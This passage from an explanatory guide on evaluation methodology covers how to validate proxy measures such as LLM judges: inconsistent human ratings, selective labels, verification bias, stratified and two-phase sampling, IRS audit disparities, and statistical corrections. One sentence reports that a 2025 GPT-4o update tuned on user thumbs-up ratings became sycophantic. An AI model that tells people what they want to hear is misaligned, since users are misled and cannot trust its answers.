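The researchers compared eight language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. In their toxicity example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh under forced choices. When the researchers allowed for ties, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. The human raters had never said which answers they would have accepted, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions. The 30% is among the largest effects they found. Evaluators can address the problem with little extra work by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option or asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. Doing this for only 100 items worked almost as well as doing it for all of them.

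A rating may also express no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of the kind developers use to train chatbots. In one exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. One person saw this exchange three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another person rated one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness, and rated nearly the same request, worded differently, 0. In 17% of pairs of prompts with the same meaning, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

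The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The labels evidently depend on who rates the prompts. But consistent raters aren't necessarily right, since someone who rates everything near 100 will be very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering raters this way produces better models.

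### Outcomes seen only for some people

Outcomes can be an incomplete ground truth even when they don't depend on anyone's opinion. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and it lends to them because it expects them to repay. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcome anyone observes.

In this invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups:

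| | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Loans granted | 800 | 400 |
| Defaults | 40 | 20 |
| **Default rate among borrowers** | **5%** | **5%** |
| Applicants refused | 200 | 600 |
| **Possible default rate among all applicants** | **4–24%** | **2–62%** |

The bottom row shows what would happen if none or all of the refused applicants had defaulted. The records are complete and correct, and show two equally risky groups. But they leave much more uncertainty about group Q, because the lender refused most of that group's applicants. A credit score that works for the 400 borrowers in Q could be useless for the 600 applicants who were refused. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states that, in general, such data can't determine a model's accuracy for the whole population, or some of the differences between groups, without further assumptions.

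The gap can also persist after a lender adopts a new model. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model's score determines who is accepted, and therefore which outcomes are available for the next round of training. Similarly, according to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), child-welfare agencies learn whether a child enters foster care only in the cases they choose to investigate. Evaluators create the same gap when they review only the answers that an automated judge has flagged.

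*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that detaining a defendant before trial hides what that person would have done if released. Even for people who are released, the records show arrests, which are only a stand-in for offences. Many researchers have considered arrests for violent crime the most trustworthy kind, partly because police have less discretion over them.

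In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested that belief on about 3.5 million violent incidents from 16 US states. For murder and rape, police arrested White and Black offenders at similar rates. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested White offenders at higher rates, largely because arrests were less common in places where more of the offenders were Black. For drug and traffic offences, earlier research suggests that minorities are more likely to be arrested. So arrest records may understate one group's offending for some crimes and overstate it for others, and no single correction would fix both. The study covers only crimes known to the police, so its arrest rates are probably too high.

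### Errors that a judge and a system share

A language model that judges another model's answers may have the same gaps in knowledge. Li and colleagues found that 36 of the 49 healthcare studies they reviewed used a judge from OpenAI's GPT family, and 27 used only GPT judges. They argue that a GPT judge will give high marks to a GPT system's mistakes when neither model detects them.

Li and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that an AI judge can share the weaknesses of the models it evaluates. The grammar-test filter that Tang and Qu studied did share the tested models' weaknesses. Li and colleagues recommend a judge from a different model family, which probably helps, but Hossain and colleagues found correlated errors even between models from different companies.

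Thomas and colleagues describe an extreme case from 2024, when the organisers of a search competition used a known language-model tool to help judge results. Two researchers, Clarke and Dietz, entered a system that ranked its results with the same tool, and the system scored well. A search engine and its evaluator both estimate how good a result is, so the evaluation is informative only if the evaluator's estimates are better. Evaluators used to ensure this by giving people days to assess what a machine had done in under a second, but that advantage disappears when the same model both ranks the results and judges them.

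To expose a shared error, evaluators need a source that doesn't have it, such as a laboratory result or an exact calculation. They can also plant errors, for example by adding a false statement to a good answer and checking whether its score falls. Thomas and colleagues have tested evaluations this way at Microsoft by deliberately making search results worse. Evaluators know these errors are real because they created them, but the method can only reveal failures to detect errors that somebody thought to plant.

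Human experts may not stay independent of AI models either. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a survey of more than 1,000 physicians in which 45% used OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinical questions. There is no sign that such use affected HealthBench, but a physician who consults a model before labelling an answer could copy the model's mistake into the ground truth.

### Good labels on the wrong cases

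A test can mislead even when every label is accurate, if its cases don't resemble real use. In the early years of the web, several teams at TREC, a series of search evaluations, tested whether links between pages helped a search engine and concluded that they were useless or even harmful. Links are extremely helpful for web search. Thomas and colleagues explain that the tests missed this because TREC's tasks and its definition of a relevant page didn't reflect what people did on the web.

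Netflix tuned its recommendations to get more clicks from real customers using the real product, but this didn't achieve its actual goal of keeping subscribers. Counting clicks more carefully would not have helped, because clicks were the wrong thing to measure.

### Does validation only swap one proxy for another?

These cases support a sceptical argument. Evaluators validate a proxy by comparing it with another measurement, but that measurement has errors too, so someone must validate it against a third, and so on. On this view, validation only replaces one proxy with another and never reaches the target. Thomas and colleagues attribute a similar view to Justin Zobel, who holds that the gap between what we measure and what we want can't be closed. They add that even a single person's judgment is unstable, citing a study in which assessors gave two nearly identical documents the same verdict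 only 76–85% of the time.

Ground truth is usually another imperfect measurement, but validation is still useful because some measurements are closer to the target than others. The diagnoses that Obermeyer and colleagues used were incomplete, but a person's illnesses are still a much better measure of their need for care than their medical bills.

Evaluators have to argue in each case that their ground truth directly measures what they care about, and human judgment isn't automatically the most direct measure. Thomas and colleagues cite work in which a language model agreed with searchers' own labels more often than hired assessors did. Even a direct measure can still be a poor ground truth. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2025, the thumbs-up ratings it relied on came from real users with real questions, but the model became sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear.

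Evaluators can also combine several imperfect measures. A *latent-class model* treats the truth about each case as hidden and infers it from the pattern of verdicts. Three yes-or-no measures can produce eight patterns, whose shares add up to 1, so the data contain seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: the true failure rate, three sensitivities and three false alarm rates. Evaluators can therefore estimate all of them without ground truth, as long as each measure is better than guessing.

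The method relies on the strong assumption that the measures make independent errors once the truth about a case is fixed. Suppose three judges all catch the same 40 of the 200 failures in the 1,000 language B conversations and miss the other 160, while their false alarms are independent. The method would estimate a failure rate of about 4% and estimate that each judge catches nearly every failure. In fact, the failure rate is 20%, and each judge catches only 20% of the failures. Three language models are therefore a poor choice for this method. It works better with measures that fail for different reasons, such as an expert review, a user's complaint and a database check.

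Evaluators who have only two measures can add a second group of cases in place of a third measure, but they must then assume that each measure has the same error rates in both groups. They therefore cannot use this method to detect proxy error that differs between those groups.

A related method treats the recorded outcome as an error-prone measure of the true one. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025), which presents two statistical packages, applies this method to failures by defendants awaiting trial. But its comparison with an existing risk tool covers only defendants the courts released, so the problem of selective labels remains.

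When evaluators can't find out the truth, they can still work out how wrong they might be. This is called *sensitivity analysis*, and it is unrelated to a judge's sensitivity. Suppose the lender assumes that refused applicants would have defaulted at between one and three times the borrowers' rate. The possible default rate then narrows from 4–24% to 5–7% in group P, and from 2–62% to 5–11% in group Q. The groups might still be equally risky, but the lender now knows how much their default rates could differ if the assumption holds.

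Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, developed a more refined version and applied it to personal loans at a large Australian bank. A standard analysis suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how different unfunded applicants would have to be from funded ones for that gap to vanish, so readers can judge whether that difference is plausible.

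Differences between decision-makers can also reduce the guesswork. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that a person turned down by one official might have been accepted by another. If applicants are assigned to strict and lenient loan officers more or less at random, the lenient officers' records show whether borderline applicants repay. There are still no repayment records for people whom every officer would refuse.

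Bounds can also be calculated when the experts are mistaken. If a system matches the labels on 70% of cases and up to 30% of the labels are wrong, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, which supports the sceptic's doubts. But some findings hold even with many labelling errors. Suppose the experts were wrong about 50 of the 1,000 conversations in language B. In the case most favourable to the judge, all 24 of its false alarms were real failures, and 26 of the failures it missed were actually sound. Even then, it would have caught only 64 of 198 failures, or 32%.

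## Choosing which cases to measure directly

The calculations for languages A and B relied on expert labels for all 10,000 conversations. A real team might be able to pay for only a few hundred, and what it learns depends heavily on which conversations it sends to the experts. Kim (2026) notes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that evaluators commonly collect expert ratings on a convenience sample (whatever cases are easy to get) and don't usually justify the sample's size.

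### Simple random sampling

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection. The team doesn't need to know anything about the conversations beforehand, and on average the sample resembles the whole set, even in respects nobody has thought of. A random 200 would contain about 13 failures and give the chatbot's overall failure rate to within about 3.4 percentage points. (All margins here are for 95% confidence.)

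The same sample is much less useful for language B because it would contain only about 20 conversations in B, about 4 of them failures. The judge catches a fifth of the failures in B, so it would most likely catch one of the four or none. A judge that caught half of all failures would also catch one or none almost a third of the time, so the team couldn't tell a terrible judge from a mediocre one.

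The number of labels needed to estimate a share p to within a margin d is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

For B's failure rate of 20% and a margin of 5 points, that gives 246 labels from B. Only a tenth of conversations are in B, so a team sampling at random from the whole set would need about 2,460 labels to get them. (If the team cares only about these 1,000 conversations and not about future ones, about 198 labels from B are enough.)

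Sensitivity takes more labels because only failures count towards it. To estimate the judge's 20% sensitivity in B to within 10 points, the team needs about 62 failures. At a failure rate of 20%, finding them takes about 310 labels from B, or 3,100 drawn at random from both languages. The team won't know the sensitivity in advance, and if it cautiously assumes 50%, it needs nearly 500 labels from B instead of 310.

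In language A, estimating the judge's 90% sensitivity equally well takes only about 35 failures, but failures are so rare that finding 35 takes about 700 labels.

### Dividing the sample between groups

If the team knows each conversation's language, it can use *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the cases into groups, or strata, and drawing a random sample from each. It then has to decide how many labels to collect for each group.

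Under *proportional allocation*, each group's share of the labels equals its share of the cases. This guarantees 20 conversations from B, where a simple random sample might happen to contain 12 or 28, but 20 is still too few. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) recommends proportional allocation for checking a language model's grammatical annotations of historical texts, which it divides into about 85 combinations of decade and genre. A sample of 1,500 lines would average about 18 per combination. The sample may be large enough to estimate overall accuracy, but it could easily miss a problem in one combination, such as newspapers of the 1860s.

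*Equal allocation* gives every group the same number of labels, which suits a team that wants to compare groups.

*Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the most precise overall estimate for a fixed number of labels n. Group h receives

n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_k S_k,

where N_h is the number of cases in the group, S_h is the standard deviation of the quantity being measured, and the sum runs over all groups. Large groups get more labels, and so do groups whose cases differ a lot from one another. For a yes-or-no outcome, S is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.22 in language A and 0.40 in language B. Language B therefore gets 17% of the labels, although it has only 10% of the conversations.

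| Design, 200 labels | Labels in A | Labels in B | Expected failures in B | Margin overall | Margin in A | Margin in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 180 | about 20 | 4 | ±3.4 | ±3.2 | ±17.5 |
| Proportional | 180 | 20 | 4 | ±3.4 | ±3.2 | ±17.5 |
| Neyman | 166 | 34 | 7 | ±3.3 | ±3.3 | ±13.4 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 20 | ±3.9 | ±4.3 | ±7.8 |

The margins are for the failure rate, in percentage points, and those based on very few labels are rough. Equal allocation widens the overall margin by about half a point but cuts the margin in B by more than half. Neyman allocation barely improves the overall estimate in this example.

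Neyman allocation also needs the standard deviations, which depend on the failure rates the team is trying to measure. If the team estimated the standard deviations from the judge's scores, the two groups would look equally variable, because the judge flags 6.4% of conversations in both languages. The formula would then go back to giving B only 20 labels. The judge's poor sensitivity in B would keep B from getting the extra labels that might have revealed the problem.

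*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a version of this rule with two safeguards. No group's estimated variability can fall below a set floor, and every group gets a minimum number of labels.

### Weighting by the inverse of the selection probability

With equal allocation, the experts would find about 5 failures among the 100 conversations in A and 20 among the 100 in B. The sample's failure rate would be 25 out of 200, or 12.5%, almost double the true rate of 6.5%, because B makes up a much larger share of the sample than of all conversations.

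To correct this, the team gives each labelled case a weight equal to 1 divided by its probability of selection. A conversation in A had a 1 in 90 chance of selection, so it stands for 90 conversations, and one in B stands for 10. The estimated number of failures is then 5 × 90 + 20 × 10 = 650, which is right. In general,

estimated total = Σ y_i / π_i,

where y_i is 1 if labelled case i is a failure and 0 if not, and π_i is its selection probability.

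Weighting can make a large difference. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a stratified random sample of tax returns each year. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) reports that, across the 13,403 audits for 2006, the average change in tax owed was $2,258 per return without weights and $964 with them. The unweighted average is higher because the sample deliberately included more of the kinds of return that tend to contain large errors.

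The method works only if every case had some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for kinds of cases that could never be sampled. The team must also record the selection probabilities when it draws the sample. Very unequal weights make estimates unstable. For example, one extra failure in the sample from A would add 90 to the estimated total.

### Two-phase sampling

In *two-phase sampling*, the team first collects an easily obtained measurement for every case, then uses it to decide which cases experts label. Kim recommends this for automated judges. The judge scores every case, and experts label a subset sampled with known probabilities.

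Take the 1,000 conversations in language B, of which the judge flagged 64 and passed 936. Suppose the team labels a random half of the flagged conversations and a random eighth of the passed ones:

| | Flagged by the judge | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in B | 64 | 936 |
| Labelled | 32 | 117 |
| Failures expected among those labelled | 20 | 20 |
| Weight | 2 | 8 |
| **Estimated failures** | **40** | **160** |

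These 149 weighted labels correctly give a failure rate of 20% (200 out of 1,000) and a judge sensitivity of 20% (40 out of 200). Without the weights, the judge would seem to have caught 50% of the failures (20 out of 40).

The margin on the sensitivity is about 9 points, compared with about 14 for 149 labels chosen at random from B. The margin on the failure rate is 6 to 7 points with either design, because most failures in B are among the conversations the judge passed, and the team can't use the judge's scores to find them.

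Evaluators can also group cases by finer levels of the judge's score. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) spreads its expert labels evenly across its judges' scores, so that rare scores are checked as much as common ones, and hides those scores from the experts. It warns that the resulting agreement figures describe the validation sample, which has more borderline cases than the benchmark's ordinary output.

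Adjusting the sampling rate to the judge's reliability only modestly reduces the number of human labels needed. Kim gives an example with 500 cases of each of two kinds, where the judge's ratings account for 80% of the variation in human ratings for one kind and 30% for the other. The most efficient design uses 94 labels, and Kim contrasts it with an equally precise one that uses 195. But few people would choose the second design, because it uses most of its labels where the judge is already reliable. By the same formula, sampling both kinds at the same rate would take about 101 labels, so the realistic reduction is about 7%. The largest reduction from a single rate in Kim's comparisons is 12.9%, when the judge is very good on one kind of case and nearly useless on the other.

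### Reviewing only what the judge flags

Some teams have experts review only the conversations that the judge flagged, because the failures seem to be there. In the example, the experts would review 640 conversations, confirming 445 failures and clearing 195 false alarms. The team would learn that about 70% of the judge's flags are correct.

The experts would not see the 205 failures that the judge passed, including 160 in language B. Confirmed failures would make up 4.5% of conversations in A and 4.0% in B, so the chatbot would appear to do slightly better in B, where it fails four times as often. The judge would also appear to have perfect sensitivity, because the team would know only about the failures it flagged.

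This is *verification bias*, a term from medicine, where doctors are more likely to order a definitive test for patients whose screening test was positive. A lender has the same problem when it learns about repayment only from the people it accepts. A team that sends experts only the cases on which two judges disagree has a similar problem, because it would miss any failure that both judges pass.

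Reviewing even a small sample of the conversations that the judge passed helps reveal the problem, unlike reviewing more of the flagged ones. A random 100 of the 936 conversations that it passed in B would contain about 17 failures, enough to show that the judge is missing many of them.

### Sampling that picks informative cases

In *active sampling*, evaluators use the scores they already have to choose the cases they expect to learn most from. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, developed a version for questions such as how polite a text seems to people of different ages. They start with a small random sample of human ratings and train a program to predict, from a rater's age and other characteristics, how far the language model's rating will be from that person's. They then collect more ratings from the groups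 with the largest predicted errors, updating the predictions after each batch. Every potential rating has some chance of being selected, so they can use weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

With GPT-5.2 as the model, people aged 50 and over were the hardest group to predict. For politeness, the method collected an average of 12.2 ratings from them, compared with 9.2 under uniform sampling, and the error in the group's estimated average rating fell from 13.6 to 11.2 points. But the average error across all age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1. For offensiveness, the error for the oldest group fell slightly, from 5.6 to 5.2, while the average error rose from 3.9 to 6.0. The method therefore improved the estimates for the oldest group but made those for the other groups considerably worse on average.

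The method can direct labels to a group only after earlier labels have shown the model failing there. Suppose the chatbot's developer began by labeling 50 random conversations, about five of them in B. The judge's verdict is wrong on 18.4% of conversations in B, so there is a 36% chance that it would get all five right. The method would then have no basis for directing more labels to B.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) chooses a whole set of cases at once. It draws 20 random sets of the same size and calculates how well the judge agrees with several other language models on each. People then label the set where that agreement is closest to the agreement across all the cases. On average, the resulting estimate of the judge's agreement with people had 18.7% less error than an estimate from a single random set, and the method needed about a third fewer human labels for the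 same accuracy.

Unlike the other designs, this one can give estimates that are wrong in the same direction every time. Unell and colleagues accept this bias because an estimate from very few randomly chosen cases can be further off. The method assumes that a set typical of how models agree with each other is also typical of how they agree with people. If all the models miss the failures in language B, their agreement there will look normal, and the selection won't favour sets with more of B. The method is a sensible way to get a single figure for a judge on a small budget, but it is poorly suited to finding a failing subgroup.

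### Rare failures and small samples

If experts examine n randomly chosen cases and find no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. (The exact limit is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05.) After 200 conversations with no failures, the overall failure rate is probably below 1.5%. But if only 20 of those conversations were in language B, the failure rate in that language could still be as high as about 15%.

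To show that a dangerous failure happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, a team needs about 3,000 conversations from each group the claim covers, with experts finding no such failure in any of them. If the experts miss half of these failures, the team needs twice as many conversations. Measuring a judge's sensitivity is harder still, because finding 62 failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000 means labeling about 62,000 randomly chosen conversations.

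Medical studies have the same difficulty when a disease is uncommon. Walston and colleagues calculated how many patients researchers need to check whether tuberculosis software works for both sexes. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points, researchers need 139 people with tuberculosis of each sex. If 10% of those tested have the disease, they must test 1,399 patients of each sex, or about 2,800 in all. One study tested 1,232 patients, of whom 139 had tuberculosis, which was enough to estimate sensitivity overall but not for each sex separately.

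By this standard, 14 of the 21 datasets that Walston and colleagues examined may be too small. The total number of patients is a poor guide. One dataset of 5,887 people fell far short because only 0.3% had tuberculosis, while another of 929 people passed because more than half did. But the second dataset passes only if the sensitivity is 90%. The study reported 71%, which would require 621 patients of each sex, and the dataset had only 282 women. Using each study's reported sensitivity still gives 14 datasets that may be too small, although not exactly the same ones.

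Even 139 cases per sex are enough only to measure each sensitivity separately. Researchers would need about 680 people of each sex with tuberculosis to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true sensitivity were 90% in one sex and 85% in the other.

### Random tax audits and racial disparity

The IRS is a rare example of an institution that measures a random sample of cases directly, year after year. Nearly all its audits are *operational*, meaning it chose the returns because it suspected an error. It also audits a stratified random sample of returns, examining each almost line by line. These random audits make up about 2% of the total, and the IRS uses them to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train the models that pick returns for operational audits.

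In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used both kinds to study whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often, and why. They had about 148 million returns for 2014, 780,627 operational audits of those returns, and 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they inferred each taxpayer's probability of being Black from name and neighbourhood.

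They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The range reflects the uncertainty about race. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants, even though selection was largely automated and didn't use race.

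The researchers needed to know only who had been audited to establish this, but they needed to know how much tax people had underreported to explain it. Operational audits reveal that amount only for people the IRS already suspected, so a study of those audits alone would have suffered from verification bias.

The random audits showed how many Black and other claimants had underreported by a given amount, and the operational audits showed how many of those claimants the IRS had selected. At every level of underreporting, including none, the estimated audit rate was higher for Black claimants, so differences in underreporting couldn't fully explain the gap.

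The researchers then treated the randomly audited claimants as a small population and simulated different ways of choosing whom to audit, keeping the overall rate at 1.45%:

| How the claimants are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
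| Most underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most predicted underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The direction of the gap depends on what the selection targets. According to public documents, the IRS's main programme for these audits targeted people who had claimed credits they weren't entitled to. Those errors, which often involve a child who doesn't qualify, were more common among Black claimants. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came mostly from business owners who had hidden so much income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and few of them were Black. As with the health-care algorithm, the choice of what to predict strongly affected who was selected.

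It probably explains only part of the gap. Even a perfect search for overclaimed credits would have produced a gap of 1.1 percentage points, compared with the actual 2.0. Elzayn and colleagues suspect that errors in the IRS's predictions contributed to the rest. For example, the birth records the IRS uses to check claims were more likely to lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

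Looking for unpaid tax of every kind would also raise the share of EITC audits that examine returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. These audits cost the IRS about $370 each, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, but the researchers calculated that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost.

The random audits aren't perfect ground truth, because auditors miss some errors. In *Tax Gap* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, examined the IRS's estimates of unpaid tax. It reported that allowing for missed errors nearly doubles the estimate of what individuals underreport, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Elzayn and colleagues expect missed errors to matter less for EITC claimants, because audits seem to miss the most among people with the highest incomes.

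Operational audits have another weakness as a source of labels. GAO found in a separate review that the IRS plans future audits using past results, including those from cases where the taxpayer never replied. According to IRS research, Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. The agency could therefore select people who resemble those who didn't reply, whether or not they owe anything.

The IRS acknowledged the disparity in 2023. It then cut the number of EITC audits, introduced a new scoring model and planned trials of two others, one of them based on the finding about business income. But *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), found that the agency had no results yet and had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity.

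### When overall precision starves a small group

The IRS has since made a similar study harder to do. It carried out about 13,500 to 15,500 random audits a year from 2010 to 2014, but planned only 4,000 for 2017 and 1,500 for 2020. It also used AI models to redesign the sample. For 2021, it chose 1,500 returns at random within groups, so that every return had a chance of selection. It chose another 2,500 because a large change in tax seemed likely.

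The new design is meant to measure unpaid tax more efficiently, and GAO reports that it may give better information about high earners. But the number of EITC returns in the sample fell from more than 2,500 a year to fewer than 500, which makes margins of error for this group at least twice as wide. It also leaves very few returns for simulations like those of Elzayn and colleagues, since 1.45% of 500 is about seven.

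IRS officials hope to fill the gap by combining the random audits with operational ones. That could work if they model well how the operational audits were selected, but those audits are the most exposed to verification bias.

Evaluators can undersample a small group in this way whenever they design a sample to make the overall figure as precise as possible. EITC returns matter little to an estimate of total unpaid tax, because the credit is capped at a few thousand dollars while hidden business income has no limit. Neyman allocation applied to dollars would also favour high earners. The formula is sound for estimating the total, but estimating a figure for a particular group requires a different sample.

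A safer procedure is to decide first how precise the answer must be in each group that matters, then use the remaining labels to improve the overall estimate. With 500 labels for the chatbot, the team could take 246 from B and 254 from A. The margin would be 5 points in B and 2.5 overall, compared with 8.5 and 2.1 under Neyman allocation. The number of labels needed rises with the number of groups. A chatbot that works in 30 languages would need more than 7,000 at 246 per language, so a team may have to start with the languages in which a failure would do the most harm.

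### When to sample again

A validation result applies to a particular judge, system and set of users, and any of them can change. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of two families of judges, Qwen3 and MiniMax, on four datasets. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up brought a clear improvement, and only on two of the datasets. On one of the other two, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% versus 77.9%). No judge was best on every dataset. A team therefore can't assume that a newer judge will do at least as well as the old one on the team's own cases.

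A new judge doesn't require new labels. The experts labeled the chatbot's answers, so the team can run the new judge on the same conversations and calculate its sensitivity in each language within hours. The original weights still apply, even if the team chose the sample partly by using the old judge's flags. The team should repeat this check after changing the judge's instructions or the program that reads its verdicts. It needs new labels only if it used the old ones to tune the new judge, because the judge would then look better on them than it is.

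A new version of the chatbot does require new labels, because it writes new answers. How many depends on the size of the change the team wants to notice. In the earlier example, an update cut the failure rate in language B from 20% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, the team needs about 200 labels from B for each version. The same update raised the failure rate in A from 5% to 5.6%, and detecting that would take about 25,000 labels per version, more than all the conversations in the example. (Giving both versions the same questions would reduce these numbers.)

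Users can also change, and companies sometimes update the models behind a judge or a chatbot, without notice. A team can catch these changes by labelling a few random conversations from each important group every week. With 25 a week from language B, it would take about ten weeks to measure the failure rate to within 5 percentage points, but a jump from 20% to 50% would probably be obvious in the first week.

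## Correcting proxy scores with a few direct measurements

A team that has the judge's verdict on every conversation and expert labels for a few hundred can combine them into a single estimate of the failure rate. That estimate can be free of the judge's systematic error, and it is often more precise than one based on the labels alone. With either of the two main ways to do this, a team that calculates one correction for all conversations can get the overall failure rate right and still be badly wrong about language B.

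### Working back from the judge's error rates

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. It takes the formula for the flagged rate and solves it for the true rate:

true failure rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate).

The validation sample supplies the sensitivity and the false alarm rate. For the 10,000 conversations, the formula gives (0.064 − 0.021) / (0.685 − 0.021), or 6.5%, which is correct.

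Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for language-model judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it when GPT-5.4 sorted 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers into similar and not similar. On a validation sample of 164 pairs, the model's sensitivity was 87.1% and its false alarm rate was 3.2%. The correction assumes that these rates are the same across all the pairs, as the paper acknowledges.

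Dividing by Youden's J also makes the estimate unstable when J is small. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula in which the variance of the estimate grows with 1/J². J is 0.88 in language A but only 0.17 in language B. Suppose experts label 20 conversations in B and find 4 failures. Even if the team knew that the false alarm rate was exactly 3%, it would estimate a failure rate of 15% if the judge had caught one of the four, and 7% if it had caught two. There is a 41% chance that the judge caught none, in which case the estimate would be −113%.

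If J is zero, the flagged rate contains no information about the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. No correction can recover the true rate from a flagged rate that is always zero. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that scored them noted a suspected bug in 125, but the developers had set the gate to respond only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

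### Adding back the measured error

The other method starts from the judge's average and adds the average error that the experts found:

estimated failure rate = mean proxy score on all cases + mean of (truth − proxy score) on the validation sample.

The true label and the proxy score are each 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the error, truth minus proxy, is +1 for a missed failure and −1 for a false alarm. Over all 10,000 conversations, the judge missed 205 failures and raised 195 false alarms, so its average error is 0.1 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's failure rate of 6.4% gives an estimate of 6.5%.

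Survey statisticians call this the *difference estimator*. Machine-learning researchers introduced it in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the two are algebraically the same for an average, and traces the survey version to 1976. If the validation sample is random, the estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the judge is, because the labels measure the judge's error, but a bad judge makes the estimate less precise.

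If the judge scores a random sample of N cases and experts label a separate random sample of n, the variance is

(variance of the proxy scores) / N + (variance of truth − proxy) / n,

as *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) sets out. N is usually large, so the second term matters most. Labels alone would give a variance of (variance of truth) / n. The judge therefore helps only if truth minus proxy varies less than truth does, and with a poor judge it can vary more.

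*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by putting a weight λ on the judge's scores:

estimate = mean truth on the validation sample + λ × (mean proxy on all cases − mean proxy on the validation sample).

Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and setting λ = 1 gives the plain difference estimator. The term in brackets adjusts for chance differences between the validation sample and the full set of conversations. If the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of all the conversations, the sample probably contains too many failures as well, so the term lowers the estimate a little.

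When N is large, the best weight is the covariance of truth and proxy divided by the variance of the proxy. The variance is then

(variance of truth / n) × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between truth and proxy. Any weight fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes. In practice teams calculate the weight from the same labels, which can introduce some bias when there are few of them.

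### One correction or one for each group

A team can calculate either correction once, from all its labels, or separately for each language. In the example, and ignoring sampling error, the results are:

| Estimated failure rate | Language A | Language B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags, uncorrected | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| One pooled correction | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Separate corrections | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |
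| **True failure rate** | **5%** | **20%** | **6.5%** |

With both methods, the pooled correction moves the estimate for language B only from 6.4% to 6.5%, but the true figure is 20%. Rogan and Gladen's formula uses the overall sensitivity of 68%, although the judge's sensitivity in B is 20%. The difference estimator adds the overall error of 0.1 points, although the error is −1.4 points in A and +13.6 in B. The pooled figure is arguably more dangerous than the raw one, because the team can truthfully describe it as corrected against expert labels.

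*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) points out that using one correction for every group biases the results whenever the proxy's errors differ between groups, even slightly.

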